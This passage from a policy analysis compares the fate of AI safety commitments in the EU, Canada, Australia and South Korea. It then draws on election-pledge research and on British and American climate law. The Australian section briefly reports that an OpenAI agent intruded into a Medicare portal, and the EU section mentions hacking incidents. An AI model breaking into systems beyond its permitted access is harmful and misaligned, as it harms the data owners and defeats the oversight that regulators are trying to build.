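| Patriots for Europe (radical right) | Did not exist | 20 of 77 | Mostly abstained; wanted more simplification |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (radical right) | Did not exist | 0 of 22 | All abstained; wanted more simplification |

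The columns describe different members because an election took place between the two votes. A vote in favour meant creating duties in 2024 and postponing some of them in 2026. The Greens and the Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", though both welcomed a new ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. That ban may explain why most Greens voted for a law they thought unnecessary.

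The 174 abstentions are the more important warning for the act's supporters. Of these, 135 came from three groups that wanted deeper cuts, the Conservatives and Reformists, the Patriots and the Sovereign Nations. In March, only 23 members abstained on Parliament's negotiating position, which passed by 569 votes to 45, according to InfoCom's *Ευρωκοινοβούλιο* (2026). The Conservatives and Reformists had backed the compromise at an earlier vote as a "necessary but insufficient step", according to ECR Group's *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators*.

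These three groups cannot loosen the act alone, but they could with the European People's Party. Together the four groups had 377 of the 718 members in June, 17 more than they needed for a majority. The act's future therefore depends heavily on whether the centre right keeps making its agreements with socialists and liberals. Member states would also have to agree, and in March their governments adopted a position that "puts the brakes on the Commission's ambitions", according to Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act*.

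### Is the EU's delay a partial lapse?

The official reason for the delay was that companies need technical standards to know what counts as compliance, and the standards were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that some countries had also not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. If the duties had begun in August 2026, companies might have paid for the wrong measures or ignored the rules without being inspected. That would have given the law's opponents a good argument for repeal, so on this view the delay helped the law survive.

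The form of the delay partly supports this view. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as outer limits. Parliament preferred fixed deadlines, and the final law has them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies not to plan for a further extension. The fixed deadlines also mean that anyone can check in December 2027 whether the duties apply.

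But the delay will permanently exempt some systems that the original timetable would have covered, because a high-risk system sold before the new date falls under the act only if its design later changes significantly. If one company sells a recruitment program in November 2027 and a rival sells a similar one in January 2028, the rival must meet the high-risk duties from the start, while the first company can avoid them for as long as it leaves the design largely unchanged. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply eventually.

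Critics who think the act too strict are not satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time. If she is right that the high-risk duties demand too much, companies will repeat their complaints as the new date approaches. An industrial plan delivered to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on 30 November already names simpler regulations as one of four conditions for success, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026). Colorado is a discouraging precedent, since its legislators delayed a law about similar uses of AI and then replaced it.

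The postponed duties have not so far lapsed or been reversed. They had not yet taken effect, so there was nothing to reverse, and legislators moved the deadline openly by a lawful vote. A second postponement would be much stronger evidence of a lapse, especially if standards were ready by then.

Legislators did not postpone the part of the act that deals with frontier models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate their models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission gained these powers as the year's hacking incidents were becoming public. Von der Leyen called in September for pacing frontier models, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen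 calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

Europe's leaders have been relaxing the deadlines for rules on everyday uses of AI while enforcing the rules on the most powerful models, so whether the EU is retreating on "AI safety" depends on which rules one looks at. The powers over frontier models are new, and a regulator that asks questions may still be reluctant to block a popular product.

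### Canada: a bill that died with the session

Canada started early, when Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and ministers later proposed adding general-purpose systems. The Liberals had no majority in the House of Commons, and the bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. That ended the session and, with it, every government bill that had not passed, including this one.

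Nobody therefore had to vote against the bill or announce its withdrawal. It had already spent two and a half years in Parliament, so prorogation was only the immediate cause of its failure. The bill left many of its main terms to later regulations, which worried companies. Many civil society groups wanted ministers to start again, because there had been little public consultation and the department that would enforce the law also promoted the AI industry. Some prominent researchers supported quick passage, but the bill lacked a broad alliance that would have made it politically difficult to abandon.

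Mark Carney, also a Liberal, became prime minister in March 2025, won an election in April and appointed Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon. Solomon said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on making sure the economy benefited from the technology. He also said the old bill would not return in its original form. Its replacement was to be lighter, with privacy as a priority.

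No comparable frontier law appears to have followed. Canada still has the AI safety institute that Trudeau's government founded in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Like its British counterpart, the institute began work without an AI law. Canada also supported the Finnish-led declaration on compulsory testing. Carney's government thus endorsed a stricter duty abroad than anything it had put into law at home. Signing a declaration is easier than passing a bill, but the government may also think that such testing only works if many countries require it.

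### Australia: guardrails that became a plan

Australia's proposal went no further than consultation. In September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry minister in Anthony Albanese's Labor government, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. Developers and users would have had to test these systems, manage their risks, keep records and make sure people could intervene. Husic asked whether to put the guardrails into existing laws, a framework law or a new AI act.

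Labor won the election of May 2025 with a larger majority, but Husic lost his post in a dispute between party factions that had little to do with AI. His successor, Tim Ayres, gave more weight to productivity. That August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on mandatory guardrails until officials had checked where existing laws fell short. The National AI Plan of December 2025 left out mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws and regulators, supported by a new AI safety institute with about A$30 million.

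The government has a reasonable case for this approach. Consumer, privacy and workplace laws already apply when a company uses AI, and regulators who know those fields may enforce them better than a new body would. The approach is weakest on frontier models, because a regulator of medicines or banks can examine the use of AI in its own field but has no obvious duty to check whether a general-purpose model can hack computers.

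The OpenAI agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal exposed that gap, though it is uncertain whether the guardrails would have prevented it. They applied to systems developed for or used in Australia, and might not have covered an agent run overseas. Enforcing an Australian rule would also have required OpenAI's cooperation or help from the American government.

It is unclear whether the intrusion has reopened the question. A new law may have seemed less urgent because the portal held aggregate data rather than personal records. A new consultation on mandatory duties, or a date for a bill, would be good evidence that the government had changed its mind. Money for cyber defence would be weaker evidence, since ministers could spend it without placing any duty on developers.

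The government openly replaced the guardrails before carrying them out, so their loss was neither a lapse nor a reversal. Albanese was prime minister throughout, so a commitment can evidently disappear without a change of party or leader if the minister who championed it leaves and nobody else in the cabinet takes it up.

### South Korea: a law that outlasted a president

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The vote was nearly unanimous despite bitter conflict between the parties. Twelve days earlier, the assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. Lee Jae-myung, from the rival Democratic Party, won the presidency in June 2025, and the act took effect under his government on 22 January 2026.

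The act's contents help to explain the vote. Legislators had merged many bills into a law that both supports and regulates the AI industry. It provides for data centres, research and training, and gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content, take extra care with "high-impact" systems, and manage the risks of models trained with more than a set amount of computing. The act tied safety to industrial growth, which both main parties wanted, unlike Biden's order, which had tied it to civil rights aims that divided the US parties.

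Agreement may also have been easier because the penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and after start-ups complained that they were not ready, the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. The law is in force, but a company that ignored it in 2026 faced little immediate penalty. Supporters of strict rules could call this a pseudo-consensus like the one in American states. A better test of the agreement will come when the grace period ends and an official has to decide whether to fine a Korean company that competes with much larger American ones.

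### Conditions and outcomes

The table compares five conditions with what had happened to the commitments by late 2026. "Outside pressure" means serious efforts by companies or another government to weaken the commitment. The EU has two rows because its frontier and high-risk duties fared so differently.

| Commitment | Statute | Cross-party vote | Funded body to carry it out | Organised supporters | Outside pressure | Outcome |
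|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Yes | In New York; mostly Democrats in California | In part, through state agencies | Yes | Strong | Intact |
| Colorado's AI Act | Yes | No | No separate body | Yes | Strong | Replaced by a weaker law |
| EU duties on frontier models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong | In force, with fines available |
| EU duties on high-risk AI | Yes | Yes | Not ready in every country | Yes | Strong | Postponed |
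| Canada's AI and Data Act | No | No final vote | No | Divided | Some | Died in committee |
| Australia's guardrails | No | No vote | No | Some, but weak | Some | Replaced by a plan without them |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly for its industrial parts | Some | In force, with fines on hold |

The two commitments that disappeared were the only two that had not become statutes. In Canada the reason was legal, since prorogation ends bills but leaves acts in place. A statute can still lose much of its content, as Colorado's did. A cross-party vote also seems to help, although California's law has survived without much Republican support, probably because Democrats have controlled the state throughout. There was outside pressure in every jurisdiction, so its presence alone cannot explain why some commitments lasted.

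Whether a law works on time may depend most on having a funded body to enforce it. The EU could enforce its rules on frontier models in 2026 because the Commission's AI Office already existed. The duties for high-risk systems depended partly on national authorities that some governments had not yet chosen.

None of this can prove a cause. There are 21 ways to choose two commitments from seven, so if the two that disappeared had been chosen at random, the probability that they would be the two without a statute was 1 in 21. Because the table tests five conditions, the probability that at least one of them would match the failures by luck could be as high as 5 in 21, or 24%. The calculation also treats the cases as independent, but New York took wording from California and two of the rows come from a single European law.

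Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. No commitment in the table had a cross-party vote and a funded body but lacked a statute, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the three. The conditions also affect each other. A popular proposal is more likely to become a statute, win votes from both parties and receive money, and its popularity might be the real reason it lasts. The table also omits how much each law demands, which could explain why legislators agreed to the Korean and American laws and why companies have tolerated them.

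It is also early to judge, because by late 2026 the Korean act had been in force for less than a year and the EU's fines for a few months. A commitment that looks secure may have lasted only because nobody has yet had a strong reason to attack it.

American states offer a better sample. Broadband Breakfast reports that the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. A researcher could match bills that impose similar duties, compare those that got votes from both parties with those that did not, and follow the enacted ones through the next change of governor.

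## What pledge studies and climate law show about lasting commitments

Governments' oldest AI safety commitments date from 2023, and few have been through a change of governing party. Political scientists have been checking election pledges since the 1960s, and Britain's climate law is 18 years old. These longer records help show whether the AI cases are unusual.

### How often parties keep their promises

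*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in the United States, Canada and ten European countries. The accepted manuscript (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016), which gives the detailed results, counts 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns.

The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if it committed the party to a specific action or outcome that someone could later check. "We support fair treatment for all" did not qualify, however firmly a party put it. They then used laws, decrees, budgets and other records to rate each pledge as fully, partly or not fulfilled. When seven of them independently rated 40 pledges, any two agreed 93% of the time on average. They agreed 74% of the time on which statements in a Canadian manifesto were pledges.

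| Who made the pledges | At least partly fulfilled |
|---|---|
| All parties that entered government | 5,044 of 8,547 (59%) |
| British governing parties, 1974–97 | 494 of 575 (86%) |
| Swedish single-party governments without a majority | 112 of 129 (87%) |
| Swedish majority coalition | 92 of 135 (68%) |

Parties that governed alone, with or without a parliamentary majority, kept more of their promises than parties in coalitions. After allowing for economic growth, how long the government lasted and other differences, the odds of fulfilment were about 66% lower in a majority coalition than in a single-party majority government. For example, if a single-party majority government had an 80% chance of keeping a pledge, which is odds of 4 to 1, the odds in a majority coalition would be 4 × 0.34 = 1.36 to 1, or a chance of about 58%.

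Governing parties kept 89% of their 755 pledges to preserve the status quo, but only 56% of their pledges to change something (4,373 of 7,792). Junior coalition partners were less likely to keep their pledges than the prime minister's party, and parties that had never governed were less likely to do so than those already in office. In coalitions, a pledge had nearly twice the odds of being kept if another governing party had made a similar one.

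### Labour's AI pledge against that record

Labour's promise of binding rules had good prospects by these standards. The party governs alone, has a large majority and has governed before. If the old British rate still applies, about one such pledge in seven fails completely, so it would be unusual for this one to lapse for good.

The old rate is an imperfect guide. It comes from five governments, four of them Conservative, and the last left office 27 years before Labour made its promise. Thomson and colleagues also gave every pledge equal weight, so a small change to a benefit counted as much as creating a new regulator. Because "partly fulfilled" counts as a success, the clause on AI in the cyber security bill might be enough for Labour's pledge to qualify, even though nobody could use it to stop a dangerous release.

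A pledge also becomes less likely to be kept the longer it goes without a bill. Suppose a government will eventually keep 86 of its 100 pledges and has started on 60 of those 86 by the middle of its term. It will keep 26 of the 40 pledges it has not started on, so an untouched pledge still has a 65% chance. If it has already started on 80 of the 86, it will keep only 6 of the remaining 20, and the chance is 30%. A study of when governments begin work on their pledges would show which figure is closer.

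Labour has kept to another promise in the same manifesto, to issue no new licences for oil and gas exploration. The government repeated it in the King's Speech of May 2026, and MPs then voted 323 to 108 against a Conservative attempt to allow more drilling, according to LBC's *MPs reject Tory bid to issue new oil and gas licences* (2026). Refusing licences needs no new regulator, and the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, has worked on climate policy for much of his career. The AI pledge, by contrast, needed a complicated bill and has passed between several ministers.

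### Why some laws last and others decay

Pledge studies usually stop once a government has acted. In his 2008 book *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined what happened to major American reforms after they passed. "The political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted," he said in an interview for the Niskanen Center, a think tank.

Airline deregulation is one of the book's examples of a reform that lasted. After Congress freed airlines to set their own fares and routes in 1978, new companies entered the market, older ones rebuilt their networks around hub airports, and the board that had controlled fares shut down. Soon few people with influence wanted the old system back. The 1986 tax reform was less durable. Congress had removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but the lobbyists who wanted those breaks could still approach the same committees, and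 over the years legislators restored many of them.

A law is therefore safer if repeal would hurt people who can fight back. These people may receive benefits from the law, have invested money on the assumption that it will continue, or work in an institution it created. Patashnik and Zelizer write that when President Lyndon Johnson introduced Medicare, he was confident older people would mobilise to protect their new health benefits. Companies can be as useful as voters. Good Authority points out that hospitals that earn money from a health programme also resist cuts.

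Scheffler (2024) argues that the compromises legislators make to pass a law can make it easier to dismantle. He studied Barack Obama's Affordable Care Act, which has lost significant sections, and concluded that new social programmes are quite vulnerable. *How long do policy changes matter*, a study based mainly on US state referendums, found no evidence that policies create their own support over time. Its data fit the simpler explanation that people stop thinking about a policy once the vote is over. If so, an obscure AI law might last for years because nobody bothers to attack it, until an incident or a well-funded campaign draws attention to it again.

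### A testing institute and a reporting duty

Patashnik's approach predicts that a government institute for testing AI models will usually outlast a duty on companies to report their own tests.

| What repeal would threaten | Testing institute | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Advice for ministers, expert testing for developers | Better information for officials and the public, which few people would notice losing |
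| Investments | Specialist staff, secure facilities, working relations with companies | Companies' reporting systems, which they could stop using and save money |
| Institutions | The institute itself | An office that reads the reports, if there is one |

British and American experience fits the prediction, since both countries' institutes have outlasted Biden's reporting duty. But Biden imposed that duty by executive order, so it would have been easier to remove anyway.

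The approach also helps explain why the American institute still tests models but has stopped publishing its research. Officials and developers use the tests. Publication mainly benefits outside researchers and the public, who have less influence over the institute's budget. A body's supporters may protect only the parts of its work they need.

Legislators could design a reporting duty to attract stronger defenders. The regular audits in Obernolte and Trahan's draft might do this. Auditors would earn money from the law, and a company that had already paid for compliance might not want new rivals to escape the cost. Critics of regulation can fairly object that auditors would have the same reason to defend the requirement even if audits turned out to be useless.

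### How British parties outbid each other on climate

In 2005 two campaigners at the environmental group Friends of the Earth drafted a bill to set legal targets for cutting greenhouse gases. MPs from the three main parties introduced it in Parliament that July, but Tony Blair's Labour government thought such a law unnecessary, according to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025).

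David Cameron became Conservative leader that December and used the environment to change his party's image. Carter and Jacobs, in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, describe an early example of the competition between the parties that followed. Ministers were arguing over how far to cut emissions under a European trading scheme, with proposals ranging from 4.1 to 8 million tonnes of carbon below the expected level. Cameron publicly challenged them to choose the upper end of that range. David Miliband, the new environment secretary, wanted to regain the initiative and persuaded the chancellor, Gordon Brown, to accept the full 8 million.

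On 1 September 2006 Cameron endorsed the Friends of the Earth campaign and published his own draft bill. By the end of the month 412 MPs had signed a motion calling for a law. In October Cameron asked Blair in the Commons, "Are we getting a bill: yes or no?" Miliband was telling colleagues that Labour could not be the only major party against the idea, and in November the government promised a bill. Ministers first planned to cut emissions by 60% from 1990 levels by 2050, then raised the target to 80%. In October 2008 MPs passed the bill with 465 votes in favour, and only five Conservatives voted against it.

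Carter and Jacobs call this a "competitive consensus", in which parties share a goal and compete to promise more. Conservative support reassured nervous ministers that the opposition would not attack them for acting. The competition continued after the act passed, and pressure from both opposition parties helped lead the government to rule in April 2009 that new coal power stations must capture at least some of their carbon. All the insiders Carter and Jacobs interviewed called Cameron's role critical. Jacobs had advised Brown on climate policy, so the account benefits from inside knowledge but may have an insider's blind spots.

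The parties did all this without much prospect of winning votes. Between mid-2007 and mid-2010, only 5–10% of people named the environment as a major issue facing Britain. But campaigners kept up the pressure, and leading politicians had made climate part of their public identity. The commitment therefore grew despite the issue's low salience, which would be surprising if parties cared only about votes.

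Parties have mirrored each other less on AI. Since the 2024 election no opposition leader has pressed the government week after week to produce a bill. Like the Friends of the Earth draft, Alex Sobel's proposal was written by campaigners, but only a little over 70 MPs and peers have asked the government to support it. It would also go much further than the climate bill, banning a technology rather than setting targets.

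### The promise to repeal the Climate Change Act

The near-unanimous vote hid a good deal of doubt. In a survey of Conservative MPs three months earlier, a third were not convinced that humans were changing the climate. Matthew Lockwood reports that figure in *The political sustainability of climate policy revisited* (University of Sussex, 2025), along with a January 2010 survey in which 141 parliamentary candidates, as a group, ranked cutting Britain's carbon footprint last of 19 priorities. Carter's *The politics of climate change in the UK* (2014) describes how criticism from the right then weakened Cameron's own commitment. When the Daily Telegraph called for repeal in 2013, Lockwood wrote in *Is the Climate Change Act safe?* (2013) that "politics always trumps law".

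Even so, a Conservative government strengthened the target in 2019 to net zero, under which Britain would remove as much greenhouse gas as it emits. The party first promised to scrap the act on 2 October 2025, under Kemi Badenoch. It argues in *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) that the law forces ministers to adopt policies that raise energy bills and drive industry out of Britain, while emissions elsewhere keep rising. The party would replace the act with a strategy for cheap energy, which it says would help people switch to electric products.

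Carbon Brief objects that the act sets targets but leaves ministers to decide how to meet them, and that gas prices were the main cause of recent high bills. But the complaint about cost has some basis. Lockwood notes that households are paying for expensive renewable subsidies from the 2000s and 2010s, and that the government's clean power plan will probably not bring big savings until the early to mid 2030s.

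Some of the act's beneficiaries defended it. The employers' group CBI (2025) called it "the bedrock for investment flowing into the UK". Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who had set the net zero target, called repeal a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025). In *The political sustainability of climate policy* (2013), which used Patashnik's framework, Lockwood had doubted that such support would be enough. The act had created new institutions and won over parts of business, but older institutions kept much of their power. He now argues that agreement between the parties protected the act, rather than the act producing the agreement.

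The act is still in force, however. In June 2026 MPs set a new emissions limit despite opposition from the Conservatives and Reform UK (Holder, *MPs back new 2040 climate target, despite Tory and Reform opposition*). Later that year the Conservatives planned to ask MPs to abolish the act and its advisory committee, but dropped the plan the night before they were due to do so. Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP, concedes in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that the reason may have been procedural, because the bill's sponsor had just joined the shadow cabinet. To repeal the act, Badenoch would need to win an election and get a bill through Parliament, while a prime minister could have abandoned an ordinary promise without doing either.

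A statute also lets outsiders enforce a commitment in court, which they cannot do with a manifesto pledge on AI. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the Conservative government's plans for meeting its emissions limits were unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones.

### How American parties divided on climate

Climate did not begin as a partisan issue in the United States. George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 presidential campaign to act on the greenhouse effect. In 1997, senators voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that would harm the American economy or exempt developing countries, so the parties also shared concerns about costs and foreign competition. As late as 2008, both presidential candidates supported a limit on emissions with tradable permits.

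Republican and Democratic voters had already moved apart by then. In Gallup's polls in the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so. Pew has asked whether climate change is a major threat to the country. The share of Democrats who said yes rose from 58% to 78% in the decade to 2022, while the share of Republicans stayed at a little under a quarter.

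The order of events only roughly fits the theory of issue evolution, since many Republican voters had become sceptical before their party's presidential candidate did. But George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto climate treaty in 2001, and conservative think tanks had been questioning climate science for years. Voters may have followed these signals rather than their latest nominee.

Policy then changed with the party in power. A bill to limit emissions passed the House in 2009 with eight Republican votes but did not pass the Senate. Obama turned to executive action and joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016. Trump left it, Biden rejoined on his first day in office, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, the same day he revoked Biden's AI order.

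In 2022, Democrats tried to make a climate law harder to repeal. Their Inflation Reduction Act, which passed without any Republican votes, offered tax credits for clean energy, and companies planned much of the resulting investment in Republican districts. In 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal every credit. In 2025, Republicans still ended or shortened many of them, including those for electric cars, wind and solar. They did so in the same tax bill from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium. Credits for nuclear power and some other technologies fared better. Beneficiaries can save part of a law, at least if the governing party does not see that part as a symbol of its opponents.

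Pew's climate figures for 2022 show a 55-point gap between Republicans and Democrats, far larger than the seven-point gap in concern about AI in 2026. But the two groups were also close on climate in the late 1990s, and a large gap opened within about ten years. The present agreement on AI is therefore weak evidence that it will last.

### What carries over to AI

Climate policy and AI safety both ask people to accept costs now to reduce an uncertain harm later, which tempts governments to postpone action. Cutting emissions eventually affects household heating, cars and bills. British MPs warned in 2026 that public consent is at risk when costs come early and unevenly and benefits come later, according to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*. Rules for frontier AI developers would mainly cost a few very rich companies, so voters would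 have less reason to rebel. But those companies can organise more easily than millions of households, and AI investors have already spent heavily on American elections.

The small number of AI companies also makes it harder to build support the way climate policy did. Wind and solar firms gain customers when governments restrict fossil fuels, and they employ people in many constituencies. AI safety rules would create work for auditors, security firms and evaluators, but probably far fewer jobs than wind and solar do. Some AI developers may defend the rules, as Anthropic's political donations suggest, but a law that depends on one or two companies could lose their support if their interests change.

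Disagreement about AI's worst harms matters most when deciding what a law should require. Governments can count emissions each year and see whether they have met a target. There is no agreed measure of how close an AI system is to escaping human control, so a legal limit on "catastrophic risk" would lead to disputes about whether a company had exceeded it. People who disagree about the danger can still check whether a company ran a required test, reported an incident or let an inspector in. The lesson about outside enforcement therefore applies best to such duties.

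AI also changes too quickly for an AI law to copy the climate timetable, under which ministers set limits 12 years ahead. But the climate act also fixes the long-term aim in law and has ministers set each five-year limit after expert advice, subject to a vote of MPs. An AI law could borrow this structure by fixing the duty to test dangerous models and requiring a regular vote on which models it covers. That would help keep the rules up to date, although each vote would also be a chance to weaken them.

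Britain's climate advisory committee offers another model for AI safety. Ministers do not have to accept its advice, but by law they must answer its yearly progress reports. They have no such duty to answer the AI Security Institute. Even if they did, the institute would still need supporters outside government, as Lockwood says of the climate committee, because Parliament could repeal the law.

Climate law is also relevant to the argument that one country should not act before the others. Carbon Brief found that only four countries had broad climate laws when Britain passed its act, and that 69 have them now, some explicitly based on Britain's. Global emissions still rose, as the Conservatives point out, so imitation was not enough to solve the problem. Imitation might achieve even less on AI if neither the United States nor China joined in.
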